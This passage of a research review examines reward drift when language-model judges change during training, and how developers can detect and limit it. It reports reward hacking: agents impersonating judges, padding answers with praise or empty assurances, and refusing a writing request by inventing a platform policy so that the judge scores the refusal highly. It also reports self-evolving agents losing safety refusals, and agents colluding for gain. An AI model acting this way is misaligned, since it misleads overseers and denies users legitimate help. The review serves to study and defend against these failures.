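dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the judge as fixed. The second, the *steering term*, measures how a change in the policy would affect its reward by changing the judge. Standard training leaves this term out.

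To calculate the steering term, they use influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a model's parameters would move if one training example counted for slightly more:

I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇_φ ℓ(x, y; φ*)

The gradient ∇_φ ℓ gives the direction in which the example pulls the judge. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the judge's loss, and its inverse converts that pull into a movement. A policy that took its influence into account would then behave as if its reward were

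r̃(x, y) = r_φ*(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩

where ḡ is the direction in parameter space that most increases the judge's average score for the policy's answers. Each answer therefore earns its present score plus the change that it would cause in the average score once the judge had trained on it.

Leaving out the second part can lead to alignment collapse even if every label is correct. Gauthier and colleagues prove this for a linear reward model, and a one-dimensional version with the constants from their simulation makes the process easy to follow. Suppose an answer's true value depends on its length y, in paragraphs, and peaks at two:

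U(y) = 10 · e^(−0.3(y − 2)²)

The judge scores an answer of length y as wy, where w is the only number it can adjust. The agent's reward is this score minus a penalty of 0.1y², which stands in for the KL term, so its best length is 5w. After each answer, the judge receives the true value and adjusts w with a learning rate of 0.005.

| Updates to the judge | Length | Judge's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
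| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Eventually | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The agent passes the best length and settles at nearly twice that, where its answers have less than a third of their maximum possible value. The judge's score is exact at the resting point, so an audit of current answers would find no error. On the way there the judge *underrates* every answer, so the loss of value doesn't depend on the agent finding answers with inflated scores. It happens because the judge can't represent a best length. As long as answers have any positive value, w stays positive and a longer answer scores higher.

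Near the resting point, k is about 0.48 and the loop settles quickly. But if the judge refitted w completely after every answer, k would be about −5.7. Starting from a length of 3.9, the next three lengths would be 4.3, 2.2 and 22. The agent responds fully to each judge here, so the judge has to update slowly for the loop to settle.

The steering term corrects the false slope. If a judge has learned the true value of two-paragraph answers, w is 5, and an ordinary agent predicts that each further paragraph will add 5 points before the penalty. A longer answer would actually be worth no more, so training the judge on it would reduce w. At two paragraphs the steering term is −5, which cancels the predicted gain. With the full correction, the agent settles at 1.9 paragraphs, where the true value is almost 10.

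If a judge is trained on correct labels with squared error, and can add a constant to all its scores, then after full training its average score for the agent's answers equals their average true value. An agent that maximises its score *after* retraining therefore maximises true value, even if the judge is crude. Training on comparisons between pairs of answers doesn't guarantee this equality, because comparisons don't determine the constant. If the judge labels its own data, an agent that anticipates retraining has an incentive to make the judge more generous.

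Gauthier and colleagues prove that, in more than one dimension, the linear judge's weights only grow or shrink along their initial direction when the agent responds exactly to each version of the judge. This is because all the answers the judge learns from lie along that direction. If the weights initially give credit for irrelevant features, no number of correct labels will remove that credit.

In their neural-network simulation, using a larger judge avoided collapse. So did training the small judge on the full history of the agent's actions, which brought the agent close to the best action. Increasing the store of recent actions from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help, perhaps because 500 actions covered only the last 100 of 4,000 rounds.

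### Testing the correction on a language model

Foresighted policy optimisation, or FPO, adds an estimate of the steering term to the agent's reward. Calculating H⁻¹ for a large model is impractical, so the method ignores H and considers only how training on an answer would change the score of that same answer. With squared error, the correction becomes

−(r_φ(x, y) − U(x, y)) · ‖∇_φ r_φ(x, y)‖²

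This lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones, most strongly where the judge's score is easy to change. In the length example, with the weight from the paper's linear simulation, this approximation would settle at answers of 2.4 paragraphs, which have a true value of 9.6.

The formula needs the true value U, which a developer usually doesn't have for new answers. A second version, called lookahead, therefore compares two successive versions of the judge:

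r_φ_t(x, y) − r_φ_{t−1}(x, y)

If the latest update lowered an answer's score, the answer was probably overrated, and the drop counts against it. Training the judge still requires labels.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions, adapted to pairwise comparisons, on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 steps, the agent wrote eight short answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest corrected score. The judge was a small language model in which only the final layer learned. The researchers then compared the trained agents on the 817 prompts of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose the better answer in each pair.

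| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first result is too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen. The second is much weaker, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 (a two-sided test would give about 0.06). Each agent comes from a single training run, so the tests don't account for variation between runs. Lookahead correctly identified the direction of the judge's error about 93% of the time, so its smaller benefit may come from misjudging the size of the errors.

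The "true preferences" in this experiment came from a frozen copy of the agent's starting model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The preferred answer was whichever one had the higher probability per word under that model. The training labels therefore rewarded predictable text, while TruthfulQA tests truthfulness. FPO may have helped by keeping the agent closer to its original behaviour, which would be useful but isn't the same as following human preferences more closely. The comparisons also leave out the starting model, so they don't show that standard training had made the agent worse.

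Some of the advantage may also come from caution. In the paper's examples, the agent trained with true preferences often declines to answer, sometimes on questions that the standard agent got right, such as whether common vaccines permanently alter DNA. Qwen was instructed to punish confident falsehoods, which favours an agent that says less. All three agents scored about 49% on a general knowledge test, so the correction at least didn't do broad damage.

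### How far the theorems reach

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues and the derivation of the steering term both assume strong convexity, meaning that the judge's loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The loss then has one lowest point, so φ*(θ) refers to a single judge. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition. Gauthier and colleagues checked it at 81 points during a run of their small simulation, and the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at all of them. Their approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one calculated with the measured curvature, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This is reassuring, but the reward model had only two layers of 32 units.

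If the judge is a network whose training loss has many low points, the retrained judge can depend on its starting weights and the order of its data, as well as on the agent's answers. A small change in the agent might then move the judge to a different low point, and no finite ε would describe the loop. None of these studies measured k for a large language model and its judge.

The theorems also become much weaker when the judge learns from a limited sample. The number of examples that Perdomo and colleagues require per round grows roughly as (1/(εδ))^d, where δ is the precision and d is the number of dimensions in the data. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and d = 10, that is about ten trillion examples, and text has far more than ten dimensions.

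With fewer examples, the random error in each round carries over into the next. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), which treats self-evolving language models as one of its applications, constructs confidence regions that account for this effect. In the opening formula, if each round adds independent noise with standard deviation s, the bias eventually has a standard deviation of s/√(1 − k²), or about 2.3s at k = 0.9. A loop can therefore keep fluctuating noticeably around a stable point even after its average has reached that point.

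A loop that settles completely may still have failed. Shafayat and colleagues' model was close to a resting point when it was giving almost the same final answer to every question. Fu and colleagues' guarantee for self-rewarding doesn't rule out settling on a wrong answer.

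## How can reward drift be detected and limited?

A rising reward can mean either that the agent is improving or that the judge is failing. To tell which, a developer has to measure the quality of the agent's latest answers by some other means and compare the results with the judge's scores. There are several ways to do this, and each can miss something.

### What to measure on the agent's latest answers

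Let r be the judge's score for an answer, between 0 and 1, and let q be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest measure is the gap between reward and truth:

gap = mean of r − mean of q

Over-rewards and under-rewards cancel in this average. Calibration is stricter. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. To measure calibration, one sorts the answers into bins by score and calculates

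calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |mean of r in bin b − mean of q in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Accuracy is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict is correct, counting a score above 0.5 as "right". Ranking is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counting as half.

The table applies these measures to four imaginary judges of the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right.

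| Judge's scores | Gap | Calibration error | Accuracy | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| 1 for every answer | +0.30 | 0.30 | 70% | 50% |
| 1 for 65 right and 5 wrong answers, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0.10 | 90% | 88% |
| 0.4 for right answers, 0.1 for wrong ones | −0.39 | 0.45 | 30% | 100% |

The first judge's gap and calibration are perfect, but an agent can learn nothing from its scores. The last judge does worst on three of the four measures. Yet if the answers were all attempts at one problem, GRPO would compute exactly the same advantages from that judge's scores as from an answer key, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation.

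Accuracy has a further weakness. Once an agent is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is 95% accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* therefore uses the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

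But a judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) also depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose a judge always accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.85 when the agent is right 60% of the time and 0.64 when the agent is right 95% of the time, even though the judge is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Reporting the two acceptance rates separately avoids mistaking a change in the agent for a change in the judge.

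These measures all need true labels for at least a sample, but the drift formula, one minus the correlation between the judge's current and original scores, needs none. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* proposes calculating it on a fixed, varied set of prompts and answers. A large enough fall in the correlation would prompt a human audit or a new rubric. The survey recommends setting the threshold relative to the initial correlation, since no single value would suit every system. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the method.

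A fixed set of old answers doesn't include exploits the agent has learned since it was collected. By definition, a frozen judge has zero drift, even while an agent is exploiting it, as in *Cooper*.

Scoring the agent's latest answers with both versions of the judge solves the first problem but can raise false alarms. For example, if each score is the answer's quality plus random noise with a variance of 1, and quality has a variance of 4 across answers, two runs of the same judge have a correlation of 0.8. If training makes the answers more alike and the variance in quality falls to 1, the correlation falls to 0.5. Drift, measured as one minus the correlation, then appears to rise from 0.2 to 0.5 even though the judge hasn't changed. A developer can check for this by running the original judge twice on the same answers.

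### A judge that stayed calibrated, until the problems got harder

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* measured most of these quantities during training. Its judge estimates the probability p that an answer is correct, then adjusts it:

r = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

The researchers fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept both values fixed. For comparison, they trained a second agent against the same underlying 27-billion-parameter model, calibrated the same way but with the reward read from its next-word probabilities.

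| Measured on the agent's own answers | Main judge | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gap over 100 steps | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Ranking | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Agent's accuracy afterwards (72.2% before) | 76.8% | 75.5% |

Halving the calibration error didn't clearly produce a better agent, since the 1.3-point difference in the last row is within the margin of error. This may be partly because of the kind of error involved. The calibration error can't be smaller than the overall gap, so most of the main judge's 0.074 probably comes from consistently scoring answers about 0.05 too low, which does little harm when training compares answers to the same problem. Another reason, according to the paper, is that in 57% of the groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so the agent could learn little from either judge's scores.

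The researchers also trained an agent only on the 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right, a gap of +0.11. The calibration error was also 0.11, which means that the judge overestimated in nearly all the bins.

The agent probably wasn't exploiting its judge, though the pattern looks similar. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout the run, and the answers didn't get longer. The judge was too confident about hard problems. A curriculum that gets harder could produce the same change in the gap, so it is safer to compare checkpoints (saved versions of the agent) on the same mix of problems.

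Recalibrating the judge may help. On programming questions, refitting the two numbers to 100 labelled answers cut the judge's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. The paper suggests doing the same for hard mathematics but includes no test of it.

All these results come from the judge's developers. They ran each setting once, on mathematics, with an agent far smaller than the judge. It is unknown whether calibration would hold if the agent were stronger than the judge.

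### What a failing judge looks like

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* studies an agent that is stronger than its judge. The agent, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, was trained on competition mathematics with the weaker Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes.

The reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. The agent's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined too, so the later fall in MCC can't be due to the agent improving.

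Some warning signs could be detected without an answer key. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the agent's solutions contained passages impersonating the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Anyone who read a handful of transcripts or plotted the length of the assessments would have had good reason to investigate.

The paper's remedy is to train the same model as both solver and critic. The critic's reward is one minus the solver's, so it rises when the critic persuades the judge that a solution is wrong. With a critic, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with an answer checker reached 77.3%.

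Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The higher peak is harder to explain this way, but the difference is only two points.

Critics can also exploit a judge. In early runs, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate until the researchers limited them to 150 words. The limit also prevents critics from properly explaining subtle errors.

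### A few true answers

Developers often have labels for some of their prompts, even when they lack them for most. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how much a few labels can help. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics, using the model itself as the judge. After each solution, they asked the judge "Is the answer correct?" and set the reward to the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes".

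Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the accuracy reached with an answer key. When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions were full of empty assurances that the answer must be correct. Accuracy also collapsed with an ensemble of four judges.

The researchers then put the true answer into the judge's prompt for a random share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the share was 10%, and declined slightly but didn't collapse when it was 1%.

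The logarithm in the reward may partly explain why so few labels had such a surprisingly large effect. In an invented example, an honest, correct solution gets a "yes" probability of 90% on an unchecked problem and 99% on a checked one, where the prompt includes the true answer. A trick solution with a wrong answer gets 99% on an unchecked problem and 0.1% on a checked one. Compared with the honest solution, the trick gains ln(0.99/0.9), or 0.095, on an unchecked problem and loses ln(0.99/0.001), or 6.9, on a checked one. Its average reward falls below the honest solution's once about 1.4% of problems are checked. If the reward were the probability itself, the gain would be 0.09 and the loss 0.989, so the break-even share would be 8.3%. The share is lower with the logarithm because a confident "no" then carries a very large penalty. Rentschler and Roberts also didn't divide by the group's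 standard deviation, which would have shrunk that penalty.

The paper's own explanation is that the true answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. This is also possible, since the judge shared the agent's weights, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The random choice of problems probably matters as well, because the agent could not tell which solutions the judge would check against a true answer. In practice, labels tend to exist for particular kinds of task, such as those with a numerical answer. An agent could learn to solve those tasks correctly and exploit the judge's errors on the rest.

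*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a technical report by the Qwen team, describes a larger system with partial ground truth. The model learns to predict what an environment, such as a computer terminal or website, would return after an action. A language model scores each prediction against a rubric, and for some of the training data, code also checks the prediction. The reward combines the rubric score and the code check in a ratio of 9 to 1.

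During training, the model learned to insert praise into its predictions, such as a remark that an operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly. The team says the code checks provided a stable reference that guarded against this. But the team also rewrote the judge's instructions and removed the model's private reasoning from what the judge received, and the report includes no separate tests of these measures.

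### How fast should the judge change?

Real systems have too many possible answers to measure the quality of each one. Sarr (2026) built a system small enough to measure them all, described in the personal blog post *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*. Each answer is a sequence of four symbols from a set of eight, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible answers, each with a fixed true quality. The agent and judge are both small neural networks. The judge starts out partly accurate and then retrains on the agent's output.

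In the basic version, true quality jumped in the first round and then hardly changed. By the third round the agent was producing almost the same sequence every time. The judge became less accurate, but its average score for the agent's output kept rising. Sarr then tried several remedies. Alignment in the table is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality.

| Version | Final quality | Final alignment |
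|---|---|---|
| Judge updated after every change to the agent | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen judge | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Several judges averaged | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Judge reset at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Judge updated a tenth as often | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Same, with small corrections from true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Judge continually corrected by an oracle | 2.21 | 0.99 |

The oracle has direct access to true quality, so it serves as an upper bound rather than a practical option. Of the other methods, slower updates helped most, and adding a few true labels improved results slightly further.

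The size of the benefit is uncertain. One of the five basic runs got stuck at a much lower quality than the others, which lowered the average. Averaging several judges avoided that outcome without raising the best quality the runs reached, which suggests that a normal basic run ends at around 1.75. Compared with that figure, slower updates gained about 0.16 instead of 0.32. Sarr also tried several settings of each remedy and reported only the best, which favours the remedies.

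The last column shows why measurements of drift need care. Three versions ended with the same alignment, 0.72, but their quality ranged from 1.61 to 1.98. Alignment here covers all 4,096 sequences, while the agent soon produces only a few of them. A judge can therefore be fairly accurate overall and still be wrong about the few answers that determine what the agent learns next.

The experiment illustrates how these quantities can diverge. It doesn't involve language, so its figures can't be used to decide how often a real judge should be updated.

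### Anchor judges, and how they fail

An anchor judge is a frozen model that scores the agent's answers without supplying the reward. If the reward climbs while the anchor's scores fall, something has probably gone wrong. The anchor could be the original version of the training judge, or a stronger model that would be too slow or expensive to use at every step.

Anchors go out of date. An anchor that scored the agent's early answers accurately may mark down a correct solution that uses an unfamiliar method, so its scores can fall even though the agent has improved. It is more dangerous when an anchor overrates the same answers as the training judge, because both scores then rise together even if the agent has not improved.

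In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as a gold-standard judge. It graded about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its grades. Some of these small judges gave a grade immediately, while others also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before grading. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training an agent, and the gold judge graded the agent's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

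When judges graded immediately, the agents' rewards approached the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's grades followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

With judges that reasoned before grading, the gold judge's grades kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Judged by these grades alone, this was a success, but the researchers then read the answers as well.

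In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The agent, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused, claiming that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The agent had learned to deceive the judge rather than to help users better, and all 100 answers that the researchers inspected used the same strategy.

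Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick didn't work. GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, didn't catch it either. It preferred this agent's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. The agent scored 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama agent, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86% on them with similar tricks.

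Standard tests of the judges did not predict the drift. A 14-billion-parameter judge that graded immediately agreed with the gold judge slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (0.88 versus 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the agent trained with the smaller judge was the one that earned high scores from the gold judge.

The small judge had learned to reason like the gold judge and had plausibly picked up its weaknesses too. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's written reasoning, the agents again scored well only with the training judge. An anchor that helped to train the reward judge is therefore a poor check on it. Choosing an anchor from another model family helps somewhat, but the agents also got undeserved high scores from GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

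A fall in an anchor's scores is a good reason to investigate, but a rise is weak evidence of improvement until someone has read the answers.

Using an anchor to choose the best checkpoint weakens the anchor further. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and the anchor's average score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring checkpoint will look, on average, about 1.5 points better than it is.

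### Designing a human audit

Suppose a judge accepts 5% of the agent's wrong answers at the start of training, and a developer wants to know if that over-reward rate later doubles. The number of wrong answers needed at each of two checkpoints is

n = [z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size), z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. With rates of 5% and 10%, n is about 435.

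Auditors don't know in advance which answers are wrong, so they have to check more than that. The last column assumes that 30% of the agent's answers are wrong.

| Rise in over-reward from 5% to | Wrong answers per checkpoint | Answers to audit per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2,213 | 7,377 |
| 10% | 435 | 1,450 |
| 15% | 141 | 470 |
| 20% | 76 | 253 |

Small changes take many examples to detect, but some of the failures in the experiments were large. When Zhou's agent trained on its own verdicts, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. A sample of about 39 wrong answers at each checkpoint would be enough to detect that increase.

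Every over-reward is among the answers that the judge accepted, so auditing only those answers reduces the number of audits needed. If the judge also accepts 95% of right answers, a doubling of over-reward raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 2.2% to 4.3%. Detecting this takes about 1,110 audits per checkpoint, instead of 1,450 when sampling from all answers. But the share would also reach 4.3% if the judge stayed the same and the agent's accuracy fell from 70% to 54%. Auditing some rejected answers as well makes it possible to tell the two causes apart.

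A few other details affect whether the numbers can be trusted:

- **One answer per prompt.** Eight answers to the same question tend to share their errors. If the correlation between them is 0.3, an audit needs about three times as many answers for the same precision.
- **Blind, mixed batches.** Auditors' standards can drift too. They should receive early and late answers in random order, without the judge's scores.
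- **A second opinion.** Suppose the agent is right on 900 of 1,000 answers and auditors wrongly fail 2% of those, or 18. The judge accepts about 17 of the 18, and each one looks like an over-reward. The measured rate is then about 19% when the true rate is 5%.
- **A stricter test for repeated audits.** Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each at 0.5% solves this, but raises the 435 to about 740.

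A random sample is the right way to estimate how often an agent exploits its reward, but it can take a long time to turn up a new exploit. Answers with unusually high rewards are a better place to look for one, because training will soon make such answers more common. Lin and colleagues chose proposals for real experiments in the same way.

A developer can combine the two kinds of sample if they correct for the uneven selection. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers have very high rewards, and auditors check 200 of those and 200 of the rest. They find 40 over-rewards in the first group and 4 in the second. Pooling the samples without correction gives an over-reward rate of 44 in 400, or 11%. Weighting each group's rate by the group's size gives (1,000 × 20% + 9,000 × 2%) / 10,000, or 3.8%.

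Finding a trick takes fewer audits than measuring how often it is used. If 5% of the answers use a trick, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If 1% use it, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance. The auditor must also recognise the trick, which is easy when the agent refuses to write an essay and much harder when it makes a subtle error in a proof.

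### When to stop, and what to roll back

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that a developer can't identify the best moment to stop training without true labels. A few labels are often enough to find it. Early stopping would have avoided the collapse in Rentschler and Roberts' runs, and Shafayat and colleagues found the stopping point with labels for 1% of their data. Stopping early doesn't repair the judge, so further training would lead to the same failure.

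It is best to set the rules for pausing or ending a run before training starts, when nobody is yet invested in a rising reward. Easily measured signals could pause the run and trigger an audit. These include a growing gap between the reward and an anchor's score, a sudden change in the length of answers or assessments, and a fall in variety. The run could end if audits show a significant rise in over-reward, but it shouldn't end just because the gap between the reward and the anchor's score has widened, since harder problems can also cause that.

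The last checkpoint that passed an audit is the obvious one to return to, but the problem may have begun earlier, because an audit with 80% power misses a real doubling of over-reward one time in five. If the run is important, re-auditing that checkpoint with a larger sample is worthwhile.

When the reward depends on the agent's history, rolling back only the agent leaves it with a reward that the discarded version influenced. In a retraining loop, the judge has already learned from the bad answers, so the developer also has to restore the judge and remove those answers from its training data. In an input loop, the developer has to restore the archive or record, and in a task loop, the proposer and its store of tasks.

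Something also has to change before training resumes, or the agent will probably find the same weakness again. The audit has produced correctly labelled examples of the answers that the judge got wrong, and adding them to the judge's training data may fix that error. But the next agent may find a different error, as happened when Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model, so the new run needs its own audits with fresh answers.

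## What do these loops show about value drift in self-improving AI?

Frontier AI models now contribute to the development of their successors, as Anthropic notes in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). This may be dangerous, because some agents and judges in the small loops moved away from their original standard within a few hundred training steps. An AI system that helps train and evaluate its successors might drift in the same way over several generations, and the drift might be in its values rather than its accuracy at mathematics.

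Here, a system's values are the choices it tends to make when aims conflict, such as whether to follow or refuse a harmful instruction. *Value drift* is a change in those choices, away from what the developers intended, caused partly by the system's role in its own improvement.

| In the small loop | In a self-improving AI system |
|---|---|
| The agent's policy | The system's values, along with its skills |
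| The agent after the next round of training | The successor |
| The judge | The overseer, meaning the models and people who grade, test and approve the successor |
| True quality | What the developers intended |

If A is a safety audit that never changes, and π_n is the system after n generations, the size of the change is

A(π_0) − A(π_n)

A positive number means the system has become less safe, but it doesn't by itself establish value drift because the formula doesn't identify the cause.

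Value drift and reward drift can occur separately. A judge can raise its scores for all answers by the same amount without changing the agent, and an agent can lose a good habit under a perfectly accurate judge if nothing in its training rewards that habit.

The comparison between these loops and value drift is weakest on the most important point, which is whether a model's goals change. A model that learns to give the same answer to every mathematics problem has become useless, but its goals haven't necessarily changed.

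### Why the inference might hold, and why it might not

The main argument for applying these findings to self-improving AI is that the loops have the same structure. An overseer built from the same model as the system it checks, or trained on that system's output, may share its errors, and nothing inside the loop will reveal them. The overseer's scores can even rise as it becomes less accurate, as in Sarr's toy experiment, and values that have stopped changing may have settled in a bad state.

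Drift could happen without anyone retraining a judge. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, a safety organisation. Agents' code, tests and documentation build up in a company's codebase, which later agents use as a reference and reviewers use to decide what looks normal. If the agents have a consistent blind spot, it can end up in the tests that should catch it. The researchers applied hazard-analysis methods from industries such as aviation to a generic developer, which they pieced together from public documents. They identified a plausible route to drift but didn't observe it.

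The small scale of these experiments is one reason to doubt that they predict value drift in self-improving AI. Most of the collapses involved small models, one narrow task and a single source of reward, and nobody intervened when the run went wrong. Even at small scale, updating the judge against outside data kept training stable in *Cooper* and in adversarial distillation. Knowing that the judge changes during training therefore isn't enough to predict drift, and the source of its labels seems to matter more.

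The research also contains few examples of the arrangement that causes most concern, a fully closed loop that modifies its own evaluator. Chen and colleagues report that nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study systems in which people still audit the results and control deployment. They also caution that the most advanced industrial work is visible only through what companies publish.

AI assistance could strengthen the overseer as well as the agent. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on testing and improving evaluation methods. This helps only if someone can check their results, so at least part of the problem shifts to another judge.

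### Safety after self-training

Accuracy can rise while other qualities decline. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, found that self-improvement raised benchmark scores but reduced the variety of models' outputs and their performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Later studies have measured safety directly.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models before and after several kinds of self-improvement. After training on their own puzzles, Absolute Zero's models gave safe responses to harmful requests less often. The researchers also repeated the training for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models, testing safety every ten steps, and found a clear downward trend in safety.

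A drifting judge can't explain this result, because Python checked the answers. The more likely cause is that the reward covered only programming, so the model wasn't rewarded for continuing to refuse harmful requests. Training on puzzles written by people might have done the same damage. It is also unclear how safe the Absolute Zero models were to begin with, since they started from base models, which haven't had the safety training that chat models receive. But safety also fell in a system called AgentGen, which started from a 70-billion-parameter chat model and trained on environments and tasks it had generated.

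SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on its recent failures, changed more visibly. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing websites.

Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights stayed fixed. The agent spent three rounds solving software problems and summarising the strategies that had worked. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% led to neither a refusal nor working harmful code, so the fall in refusals overstates the practical harm. This is an input loop, so deleting the summaries should undo the change.

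In another test, the researchers wrote 40 histories in which a questionable action, such as a customer-service agent giving refunds, had earned good feedback. They gave leading models these histories as memories. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had succeeded before, against the interests of the user or the business. Because people wrote the histories, the test shows how models respond to a misleading record, but it doesn't measure how often they would create one.

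### When breaking the rule pays

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, also changed only the agent's history. Their agents could solve a mathematics problem by reasoning alone, which lost them 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, which lost them 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem or 42 on an easy one.

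The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool appropriately, one with DPO and one with GRPO. They then put zero to five easy problems in each agent's history and tested the agent on hard ones.

| Model | Tool use, no history | Tool use, five easy problems | Accuracy, no history | Accuracy, five easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| With DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
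| With GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Five easy problems were enough to undo the extra training. Han and colleagues conclude that the specially trained models ended up worse than the original, but the evidence is weak. The percentages are consistent with a test of 157 problems, which would give each accuracy a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The fall in tool use is much clearer, but using a calculator less often isn't much of a change in values.

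Their second experiment is closer to the subject. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B repeatedly chose whether to collude. In one version, each colluder's capital grew by 20% if at least four agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. The capital of agents who stayed out didn't change. Colluding therefore paid on average if it succeeded more than half the time.

At this threshold, untrained agents chose to collude 76.8% of the time. Training against collusion cut the initial rate to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. If the agents chose independently, a colluder would succeed about 87% of the time after DPO and 48% after GRPO. GRPO had thus brought the group roughly to the point where collusion stops being advantageous, but not far beyond it.

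All the agents then learned what the others had done and earned. Over three rounds, collusion rose again where two or four colluders were enough to succeed, but early failures discouraged it where six or eight were needed. The drift followed the incentives rather than a general tendency of repeated interaction to corrupt the agents.

### A collapse with a fixed grader

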